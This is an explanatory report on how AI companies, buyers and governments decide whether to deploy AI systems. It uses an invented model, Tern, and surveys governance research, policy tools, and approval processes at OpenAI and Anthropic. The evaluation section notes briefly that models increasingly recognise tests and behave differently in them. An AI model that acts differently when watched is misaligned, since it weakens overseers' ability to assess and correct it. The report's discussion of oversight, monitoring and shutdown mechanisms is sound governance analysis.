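# How institutions decide whether to deploy AI, and how this differs from technical AI safety

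## What a deployment decision is, and what technical safety work is

Deployment means putting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to use, whether for the public, for selected customers or inside the company that built it. A deployment decision is the choice of whether to deploy a system, for whom, under what conditions and when to stop. The companies that build AI make these decisions, as do the hospitals and government agencies that buy it. Technical safety work is the research and engineering that makes a system behave as intended, or measures whether it does. AI governance refers both to the norms, rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and to the study of them.

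Aviation has a similar division of labour. Engineers can estimate how often a given aircraft design will fail catastrophically. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, decides what failure rate is tolerable for the American industry. AI has no settled equivalent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

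### Developers, deployers and the firms between them

A developer is the organisation that trains a model. Training means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, using examples until the model produces the kind of output the developer wants. The trained model turns inputs into outputs, but it is not much use until someone connects it to a chat window, a content filter, a search tool or a company's records. The assembled product is a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with an interface and other software. A developer can offer the finished system or release the model by itself for other firms to build on.

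A deployer is an organisation that uses another party's AI system in its own work. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the European Union's AI Act, defines the term in nearly the same way. Under that definition, a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A "provider" develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A hospital that runs a chatbot for its patients is therefore a deployer, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash at home is not.

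Many products also involve a firm that builds a specialised tool on a model, usually one trained by somebody else. The Act's term for such a firm is "downstream provider". The meaning of "developer" varies. Bengio and colleagues apply it to any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI, including downstream providers. Using it only for the organisation that trained the model makes it easier to keep track of who decided what.

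### What technical safety work covers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. It excludes research on AI policy, so it is a fair guide to what technical researchers think their field includes. The agenda has four parts. Risk assessment estimates how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking the result against the specification. Control means monitoring a system once it exists and intervening when it goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for the failures and misuse that still occur, for example by patching vulnerable software faster.

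Within development, the agenda uses two terms from systems engineering. Verification means checking whether the product meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification and the product meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. A tool that writes discharge letters exactly to specification, but in a format no family doctor can read, would pass verification and fail validation.

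Alignment is the part of technical safety work concerned with making a model's aims and conduct match what people intend. Training can fail to achieve this in at least two ways. The developer may reward a stand-in for what it wants. For example, rewarding answers that users rate highly can produce a model that flatters them. The model may also learn a goal that fits every training example but differs from the intended goal in a new situation. Whether a model is aligned also depends on whose intentions are meant. Bengio and colleagues note that these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and that they conflict. A model that writes ransomware because its user wants it is aligned with that user but is not safe. Their glossary defines safety more broadly than alignment, as being unlikely to cause harm through either malfunction or misuse.

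An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark scores the model on a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. An uplift study measures how much a model helps by comparing people who attempt a task with it against people who attempt the task with, for example, only the internet. Casper and Mindermann stress that an evaluation's results may depend substantially on the tools, memory and surrounding software that the testers give the model. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and behave differently in them. A low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than it looks, because the testers may have failed to draw the ability out.

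### What AI governance adds

Like most introductions, the textbook chapter *Governance Foundations* distinguishes technical safety work, which aims at reliable and aligned systems, from governance, which deals with the wider problem of managing AI's effects on society through company practice, regulation, standards and international coordination. A definition from the political scientist Allan Dafoe fits deployment more closely. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) describes governance as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. It separates this descriptive sense from a normative one, in which governance means a *good* set of such processes, one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. A company whose chief executive informally approves every release has governance in the descriptive sense,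 but not necessarily in the normative one. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022) extends the term to policy and research work aimed at good outcomes, so "AI governance" can refer to a field of study as well as to the rules it studies.

The basic distinction is between technical and institutional questions. The technical questions are what the system can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold, and better measurement gives better answers to them. The institutional questions are whether that is good enough, who has the authority to say so, who bears the harm if they are wrong, and what would reverse the choice. Even perfect measurement would not settle these. Risk management, the older discipline from which much of the vocabulary comes, makes the same distinction. Ziosi and colleagues separate risk analysis, which estimates likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, in which the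 organisation compares the estimate with criteria it set beforehand and decides whether to accept the risk. The distinction is useful even though it is disputed whether the two kinds of question stay separate in practice.

### One model, from training to withdrawal

Suppose a company called Northmoor has just finished training a language model called Tern. Both are invented, as are all the figures that follow.

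**Testing.** Northmoor first has to choose what to test Tern for, and for how long. Its engineers can test whether Tern writes working attack code for known software flaws, and they find that it does so for 12 flaws in 100. They can add a filter that blocks requests for such code, attack the filter themselves, and find that it stops 99 requests in 100. These results don't determine how much testing is enough. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not show that the risks are low, since red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources. Someone at Northmoor therefore has to decide whether six weeks is enough and whether outsiders should test Tern too. They should also have decided, before the result came in, whether 12 in 100 would change the company's plans.

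**Use inside the company.** Northmoor's programmers want Tern to write code for them. This is internal deployment, the use of a model by its own developer before or without any outside release. Ziosi and colleagues note that the most advanced systems are often used this way first. The engineers can check whether Tern stays within the permissions they give it and whether their monitoring catches it when it doesn't. The company must decide whether this use needs anyone's approval. If the company treats it as a continuation of research, the decision falls by default to whoever has an account. The programmers benefit from using Tern, but other people will bear the loss if it damages computers outside the company.

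**Some customers.** Next, Northmoor considers offering Tern to 50 firms whose identity it has checked. Suppose these firms together send ten requests a month for attack code. With a filter that stops 99 in 100, one request gets through about every ten months, and Northmoor can find out who sent it. The engineers have little new to measure except whether the filter holds up against real customers. Most of the open questions are about the terms: which firms qualify, what the contract forbids, who reads the logs, and who at Northmoor may cut a customer off.

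Now suppose Northmoor opens Tern to the public, and the requests for attack code rise to 100,000 a month. The filter's score is unchanged, but about 1,000 requests a month now get through, from people whom Northmoor mostly cannot identify. An evaluation result that supported the limited offer may not support this one. The people who bear the harm have changed too. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because many of the harms fall on third parties, such as people depicted in sexual images without their consent, and the company doesn't pay the full cost. The form of the release also matters. If Northmoor runs Tern on its own computers and customers reach it online, it can later tighten the filter or switch the service off. If it publishes Tern's weights for download, known as an open-weights release, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

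After Tern's public release, other organisations have to make their own decisions about using it. A software firm that builds a tool on Tern to draft discharge summaries for hospitals has to decide whether the tool is fit to sell. Northmoor's tests help only a little, because Northmoor was checking for attack code and the firm needs to know how often a summary leaves out a drug. A hospital considering the tool can then measure the omission rate on its own patients' records, which may be messier than the firm's, and may find that 1 summary in 200 leaves out a drug it should include.

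Whether that is acceptable depends on how often tired junior doctors make the same omission, whether a doctor reads each draft before signing it, and which drugs are left out. Someone in the hospital has to weigh these things and answer for the result to patients and others. The managers of a benefits office considering Tern for letters to claimants would need different tests and a different standard, because a mistake there might leave someone unable to pay the rent.

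One model therefore passes through many deployment decisions. Separate bodies make these decisions using separate evidence, and approval at one point does not carry over to the next. The bodies have unequal power. A hospital can refuse a model that its developer has released, but it cannot obtain one that the developer has held back. Responsibility also becomes hard to assign. Bengio and colleagues observe that it is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that people who are harmed may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice.

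Eight months later, the hospital finds that the tool has been dropping blood thinners from its summaries. The technical work is to find out whether the fault lies in Tern, in the software firm's product, or in how the hospital formats its records. If Northmoor had updated Tern in the meantime, the hospital's original tests would have been run on a model it no longer uses. While that work continues, somebody must decide whether to keep using the tool or withdraw it.

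The European Commission's page lists two measures for this situation. Withdrawal aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall aims to get a system back from the deployers who have it, or to take it out of service or disable it. If the software firm only stops selling the tool, the wards that bought it last year will keep using it. If the firm disables it everywhere, every ward that relies on it must find staff to write summaries by hand that evening. The hospital can also stop using the tool without waiting for either company, provided it has already decided who may give that order.

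## What governance research tries to achieve, and with what tools

After Northmoor's engineers finished measuring Tern, other people still had to decide what to do with it. Much governance research tries to prepare those people for that decision, and to prepare the regulators, customers and governments who might want to overrule them. Dafoe wrote an early research agenda for the field in 2018 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford.

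### Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe sees the governance problem as finding the global norms, policies and institutions that give advanced AI the best chance of doing good. By advanced AI he means systems much more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. He imagines a leading laboratory that sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could develop techniques within 6 to 24 months for outdoing people at cyber-operations, persuasion or perhaps AI research. It doesn't know which abilities will arrive first, or how hard they will be to make safe. Dafoe wants researchers to work out beforehand what to tell such a laboratory and the governments around it, including which deployment plans are likely to turn out well for the world.

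In his account, governance concerns whether the people who build and use AI have suitable goals and incentives, and enough time, training and support to act on them. If Northmoor's chief executive wants six more weeks of testing but expects to lose her main investor if she waits, better tests will not solve her problem.

Dafoe sorts the research into three clusters. The first, the technical landscape, covers the technical facts that determine what is possible. Researchers ask how quickly AI improves as developers add computing power, data and talent, and whether dangerous abilities will arrive one by one or nearly all at once. They also ask whether outsiders can tell a safe system from an unsafe one without intrusive inspection. If outsiders can't, they have no way to check a promise to release only safe systems.

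AI politics concerns groups that want different things from AI, as developers, residents and businesses want different things from a city. Researchers study whether AI surveillance and persuasion would make dictatorships more durable, when a state would take over AI research or close it to outsiders, what starts a race between countries, and how countries could get out of one.

The remaining cluster, ideal governance, concerns the overall plan: which values institutions should serve, who is entitled to make which decisions and by what voting rules, and how to keep the institutions from coming under a dictator's control. Dafoe called it the least developed cluster, both in his document and among the people working on AI governance. Slides from one of his talks, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) hosts, add a heading for policy, meaning translating long-term goals into concrete near-term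 actions.

### How the research is meant to have an effect

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe says he expects governance research to do good by producing assets that help people make important decisions well. These people may be chief executives, generals, diplomats or AI researchers. An asset can be a written answer to a question, an adviser whom the decision-maker already trusts, or a shared view of how serious a risk is.

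Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lies outside its written answers, chiefly in building a field of people with expertise, connections and authority. Funders often expect research to deliver written answers, as vaccine research would, and he thinks this "product model" badly undervalues governance research. For technical safety work, he puts the written product's share of the value higher, but still below half.

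Dafoe's main illustration is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Groves almost blocked it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it poorly. Nobody could have drafted the right plan years earlier, because too much depended on the personalities and bargains of the moment. Dafoe concludes that a blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, but that the people who tried to write it would be better prepared when the time came.

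The history supports the claim that individuals matter, but not the 80% figure, which is Dafoe's own estimate and isn't based on measurement. The theory also makes the field's success hard to check, because a growing network of well-placed experts counts as a benefit of research even if no decision improves. Dafoe acknowledges that written answers become more valuable as a problem gets more concrete and urgent. A company that must choose a release threshold this month, for example, needs a specific number more than it needs connections to experts.

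Dafoe's career follows the theory. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had been advising DeepMind's leaders informally and joined the company because he could have more effect from inside, where he understood the decisions better and could reach more of the people making them. An adviser employed by the company also depends on it, which could matter when the right advice is to hold back a product.

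The 2020 essay also distinguishes misuse and accidents from structural risks. With misuse or an accident, some person or group could have prevented the harm just before it happened. Structural harm can't be blamed on any one person or group, just as no single driver or manufacturer is to blame for the urban sprawl and climate change that the combustion engine led to. Improving individual deployment decisions therefore has a limited effect on structural risks. A thousand firms could each make a defensible choice to automate their junior jobs and together leave a generation without a way into work.

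Dafoe's 2022 overview develops this wider view. He treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, as an information technology like printing, and as an intelligence technology that raises new problems of control. He infers from the first comparison that AI could in principle make everyone better off, but only if somebody compensates the losers. He also considers whether institutions fit the harms they have to manage. For example, a national regulator has little reason to count the damage a domestic company's model does abroad. He recommends that researchers pursue "scalable governance", meaning work on present problems that will still be useful if those problems become extreme.

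### Problems, options and proposals

Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts several years of this research by purpose. Problem-clarifying work tries to establish the facts that determine which policies make sense. Some of these facts are technical, such as how hard alignment will be. Others concern deployment, which for Maas means who is likely to develop advanced systems and how they will use them. Still others concern governance, such as how much the public trusts developers. Option-identifying work lists the actors who could influence AI, the tools each has for doing so, and the ways other people could persuade them to use those tools. Prescriptive work makes recommendations.

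Suppose a proposal would require companies to obtain a licence before releasing the most capable AI models. To judge it, a legislator needs to know how many companies could build such a model in the next few years, which is a problem-clarifying question. She also needs to know whether an existing agency has the power and staff to issue licences, which is a question about options. Drafting the licence is worthwhile only after she has answered both. People who seem to disagree about the draft may instead disagree about how many companies could build such a model.

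Maas found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. This imbalance is understandable in a young field, but it means the literature helps officials understand why a decision is difficult more than it helps them make it. Maas estimated that his review captured at best about 70% of the relevant work, partly because much of it is unpublished.

### Technical tools for governance

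Some of the help that AI governance lacks is technical. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work can show where a rule is needed, help policymakers see which of several rules would work, or make a rule enforceable. Unlike technical safety work, it doesn't aim to make a system safer directly. The two overlap, though, and the paper says that its own chapter on security could equally count as safety research.

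They arrange the open problems in a grid. One side lists six capacities, or things that somebody governing AI needs to be able to do:

- assess systems and their effects
- get access to systems and data
- verify claims about them
- secure them against theft and tampering
- turn principles and laws into technical requirements
- monitor how the whole industry is changing

The other side of the grid lists four targets: data, compute (the chips and other hardware that AI runs on), models and algorithms, and deployment. The last two capacities apply to every target at once, so the grid has 16 cells plus two rows that span all four targets. Under deployment, assessment means measuring a system's effects on its users, and access means letting researchers study records of real use without exposing the users.

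The cell that combines verification and deployment includes a problem that the hospital using Tern has already met. The hospital could not rely on its earlier tests if Northmoor had changed the model since. Reuel and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking a specific claim, in this case that the system answering today is the one the auditor examined. The hospital cannot check this by inspecting the model, because Northmoor keeps the weights secret.

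Reuel and colleagues describe a possible solution that uses secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of hardware that can certify which program they are running. The developer loads the whole system, including the steps that process the model's inputs and outputs, into a cluster of enclaves, where the auditor studies it. After the audit, the cluster issues a certificate that identifies exactly what the auditor examined, and the certificate goes into a public registry. A user can then request a certificate with each answer and compare it with the one in the registry. If the developer has changed any part of the system, the certificates will not match.

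The scheme has several weaknesses. Developers may update their systems more often than auditors can examine them, which would make mismatches normal and teach users to ignore them. Running everything in enclaves takes a lot of extra computing, so Reuel and colleagues expect it to suit only a few critical systems unless the methods improve. Researchers have found vulnerabilities in earlier enclaves on ordinary processors, and when the paper appeared they had done little independent testing of the newer ones on AI chips. A match would also show only that the system is the one that was audited. Someone would still have to decide whether the audit was thorough enough and whether a small change to a filter requires a new one.

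### Different aims

The aims of a research agenda determine which decisions its researchers treat as open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that worked on alignment for two decades before turning mainly to policy. Barnett and Scher think AI's present course will probably lead to human extinction, so they focus less on how a company should release its next model than on whether the world could stop all companies from building and deploying dangerous ones.

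Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions under four scenarios. They favour an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere, followed at some point by a global Halt that might last decades. The questions include how governments could monitor the chips they know about and what an emergency plan should contain. The other scenarios are a race by the United States government to build and control advanced AI, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects.

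Barnett and Scher rate the Halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium risk for locking in a bad political order. They rate light regulation as high risk for loss of control and misuse. These ratings are their judgement, and depend on their premise that people will by default lose control of any superintelligent system built soon. Someone who thinks alignment is a tractable engineering problem would rate these options differently. Barnett and Scher argue that such a person should still want the Off Switch, because the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism. That argument supports monitoring more strongly than it supports a moratorium lasting decades.

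Allen and Hubbard, in a paper for Harvard's Ash Center, derive the tasks of governance from power-sharing liberalism, a political theory that gives people's share in political power the same weight as their private rights. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) emphasizes consensus and mutual trust between governments, companies and researchers, so that frontier AI serves humanity's common well-being. Another aim is to avoid concentrated power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) cites a report by the research group Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

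### The tools

No single body can put any of these aims into practice. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes control over frontier AI as polycentric, meaning that several partly independent bodies each have a means of control and monitor one another. Some of these controls work before a release and others only after harm has occurred.

All of these tools can fail or have harmful side effects. *Position* (2024), which argues that effective governance needs more technical research and talent, warns that badly designed registration, disclosure and approval rules may fail to make products safer while burdening research and favouring large companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system, adds that established firms may capture the regulator and that developers may move to countries with weaker rules.

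| Tool | Deployment choice it acts on | Who wields it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Which tests and safeguards a system needs before use | Standards bodies, industry, governments | A system meets the standard but is unsafe in a use that the drafters did not foresee |
| Audits | Whether to rely on a developer's claims | Outside auditors, on behalf of developers, regulators or buyers | The auditor gets too little access, or the developer changes the system afterwards (Reuel and colleagues) |
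| Licensing | Whether a developer may train or release a model at all | Governments | Small firms cannot afford the process, and approval adds no safety (*Position*) |
| Liability | Whether a release is worth the risk of paying for harm | Courts and the people who sue | Victims cannot trace the cause, or the harm exceeds what the company can pay |
| Disclosure | Whether regulators, buyers and the public have grounds to object | Governments, large customers | Developers file reports that nobody has the expertise to use |
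| Compute controls | Who can train or run frontier models at scale | Governments, chipmakers, cloud companies | Smugglers evade them, and they block harmless uses (Reuel and colleagues) |
| Procurement rules | Whether to buy a system, and on what terms | Public agencies, hospitals, other buyers | Buyers cannot judge the answers, or have no other supplier |
| International agreements | Whether any country may deploy a dangerous system | Governments, international bodies | Nobody can verify compliance, or an important country stays out |

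Compute controls attract a lot of research because chips are easier to find, count and withhold than data or software. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* proposes combining these controls with licensing. Developers would need permission for any training run above a set amount of computing, and access to the newest chips could depend on accepting oversight. The burden would be limited, since only a few companies can train frontier models, and each does so only once or twice a year.

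*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main policy instruments assume, without showing, that hardware-level controls are technically feasible. For example, Reuel and colleagues recount that Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the American export controls of October 2022 but could still perform complex AI tasks, and was a top seller in China until the US government tightened the rule a year later. Officials also could not tell where a chip was once it had left the country. One proposed remedy is to time the signals between a chip and a network of trusted servers, because a more distant chip takes longer to reply.

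Liability would depend less on officials. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. In a 2025 paper on the choice between tools, cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Gabriel Weil calls liability the "indispensable core". The threat of a lawsuit works best for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. A drug missing from a discharge summary may qualify if the patient's lawyers can establish which company's product omitted it. A pandemic would not, because no court could make the company pay for it.

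Buyers can act without waiting for a new law. *Who Can Say No?* recommends a procurement process in which suppliers must answer a fixed set of questions to win a contract. It describes agreements among the laboratories, which are not binding, as less promising.

In 2018, Dafoe sketched a range of institutions for international AI agreements. The weakest would only set safety standards. Stronger ones would rule on violations and authorise sanctions, or enforce the rules themselves, and the strongest would take over the development of dangerous AI. He thought AI was in some ways less suited to such cooperation than other fields, because countries would struggle to agree on what counts as compliance and to check it quickly. But it could be more suited in other ways, especially if countries came to see an unrestricted race as a threat to everyone's survival and cooperation as hugely rewarding.

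### Conflicts and omissions

Suppose Northmoor is considering whether to publish Tern's weights. A researcher who mainly fears catastrophe will probably object, because nobody could recall the copies. A researcher who fears concentrated power may support it, because no single company would control the model. Clinics that cannot afford a subscription would benefit, but people whose faces appear in sexual images would have no company to ask for help.

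The sharpest conflict is between security and freedom from control. Dafoe noted in 2018 that preventing extreme risks might require centralised control over AI development or extensive surveillance of AI projects. Barnett and Scher accept that governments could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, but reply that careful design and enforcement by many countries would reduce the danger. They also list slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a Halt. Reuel and colleagues note that a hardware mechanism for revealing secret training runs could also be used to spy on people who use their chips legitimately. Their grid contains a smaller version of the same conflict, because giving outsiders access to a model makes the model easier to steal.

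Critics also object to the agendas' assumptions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe describes the complaint that treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, as inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else. He replies that reformers need a realistic picture of what they can change, since military and economic competition pushes societies to adopt technologies they might prefer to refuse. This is a good reason to study competition, but it doesn't show that any particular outcome is inevitable. Definitions of the field differ on this point. The one in Dafoe's 2018 agenda covers navigating the transition to advanced AI, whereas Maas's also covers choosing what role AI should have.

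Researchers also disagree about how much attention to give present harms. Dafoe's 2018 agenda deliberately concentrates on extreme risks and addresses readers who share that priority. Some scholars see a conflict between this approach and AI ethics, which is more concerned with harms such as discrimination. In his later overview, Dafoe calls that framing unhelpful because much of the necessary work overlaps. Audits, for example, can test a system for bias and for whether it would help someone make weapons. The overlap matters less for research budgets, which still have to be divided between topics such as treaty verification and the use of AI in benefits offices.

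Reuel and colleagues caution against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values. For example, they say that no tool will ensure affected countries are included in international decisions. Their catalogue also leaves out government use of AI, and it doesn't target organisations' internal processes, because the difficulties there are mostly not technical. A public hospital could therefore learn from it how to confirm which version of Tern it was running, but not which of its managers should have the authority to turn Tern off.

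## Who inside an AI company can approve or stop a release

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a new model, or names someone else to decide. At Anthropic, under the rules it published in 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide together. Both companies have also set up committees and boards, some of which can stop a release while others can only advise against it.

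### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose current published version dates from April 2025, sets out the company's approval process. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some systems for internal use only, and major changes to existing models, such as publishing the weights. Before deployment, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee drawn from several parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that OpenAI set in advance.

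If the model has reached one, the group also considers a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend the release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

The recommendation goes to the chief executive or the chief executive's stand-in, who makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The SAG can't veto a launch, and it can't delay one by prolonging its review because leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has final say within the group. If a member objects to a launch that leadership wants, the same leaders decide whether to reappoint that member. Employees can request a summary of the test results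 and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for the chief executive to overrule the group quietly.

The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, sits above the chief executive. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) says the committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. The *Preparedness Framework* also lets the committee demand reports and reverse a decision. The framework promises it "visibility into processes", but doesn't say that it will see every report before a launch, so the committee may have to know that something is wrong before it can ask for the right document.

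The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks for European purposes. The framework refers readers to the 2025 document for details of who approves a deployment.

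Outsiders can't tell how often the committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Under the published rules, the chief executive would have made those decisions. They are evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay, but not that any other body can impose one over the chief executive's objection.

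These arrangements are also changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The November document describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and then to outside release, and says the SAG "may" review the company's conclusions. The 2025 rules had the group review every deployment they covered, so the new wording makes its role less certain.

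The SAG also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, the SAG could have less evidence to work with even if it kept all its formal powers.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's approval steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. Under that version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer receive a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report. The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions and making sure the policy has enough resources. Before deployment, the chief executive and the officer share their decision with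 the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the Safeguards Report and any internal or external feedback.

Directors and trustees therefore learned of a risky release while they could still object, but version 2.2 didn't require their consent. The officer also wasn't clearly independent of management. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who had co-founded the company with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five others. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3 in February 2026, so the present procedure may differ in some details from the 2025 steps.

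The Trust's main power is over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four out of seven. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus doesn't give the Trust power to dismiss the chief executive directly.

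If the trustees wanted to stop a release that Amodei supported, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the board would then have to overrule or dismiss him. The model could easily be released before that happened. If Anthropic was running the model on servers it controlled, a new board could still order the company to withdraw it afterwards.

Neither the board nor the Trust is publicly known to have blocked a release, but Anthropic has held a model back. In a March 2023 essay on its approach to safety, the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. Anthropic did not yet have a responsible scaling officer, and the decision mainly shows that the founders were willing to wait.

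### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Selling so much of a company to outsiders would normally give them a say in who runs it, but Anthropic arranged its shares to prevent this.

Just before completing its IPO, Anthropic was due to issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder still at Anthropic gets one vote on how to use the share. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Trust, whether they want faster or slower releases.

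The listing therefore protects the founders from investors more clearly than it protects the public from the founders. The Trust remains the main check on the founders, but its independence is limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, which may not make it good at judging AI safety. An honest and capable trustee may still not know whether to rely on a test of a model's ability to attack computer networks.

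Anthropic's board now also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules also exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

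Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will lapse and the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace all the directors at one election. They would also make it harder for ordinary shareholders to remove a reckless board.

### The three lines of defence

In 2023, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence" model, which banks and other businesses with serious risks often use to divide the work of managing them. The first line is the people who run the business and take the risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who set limits, monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. In a bank, for example, a loan officer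 approves a mortgage, a risk department limits how much the bank can lend against a house, and auditors check whether loan officers keep to the limit.

At OpenAI, the research teams and chief executive would be in the first line of defense. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) resembles a second line, but the chief executive can appoint its members and disregard its advice. Stelling and colleagues note that it was unclear whether Anthropic's responsible scaling officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. The distinction matters because an officer who approves a launch has a stake in defending it later.

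The three lines of defence model also has a poor record in banking, one of the industries that developed it. After the financial crisis, the British Parliament's Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security, partly because it blurred responsibilities. A risk department that depends on traders for its information and status won't challenge them very effectively, whatever its formal position in the bank.

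### Scoring the companies' rules

The assessment by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025, compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They gave less credit for saying that a company "may consider" something than for a firm commitment. One researcher did the initial scoring for the governance criteria and another for the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

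| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median company scored 20% on governance. A company that combined the best governance commitments in its competitors' frameworks would have scored 75%, so most of the missing commitments are ones another company has already made. For example, G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk.

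Companies did best at describing how they decide to go ahead, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They did much worse at describing who would challenge that decision. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer and seven for internal audit.

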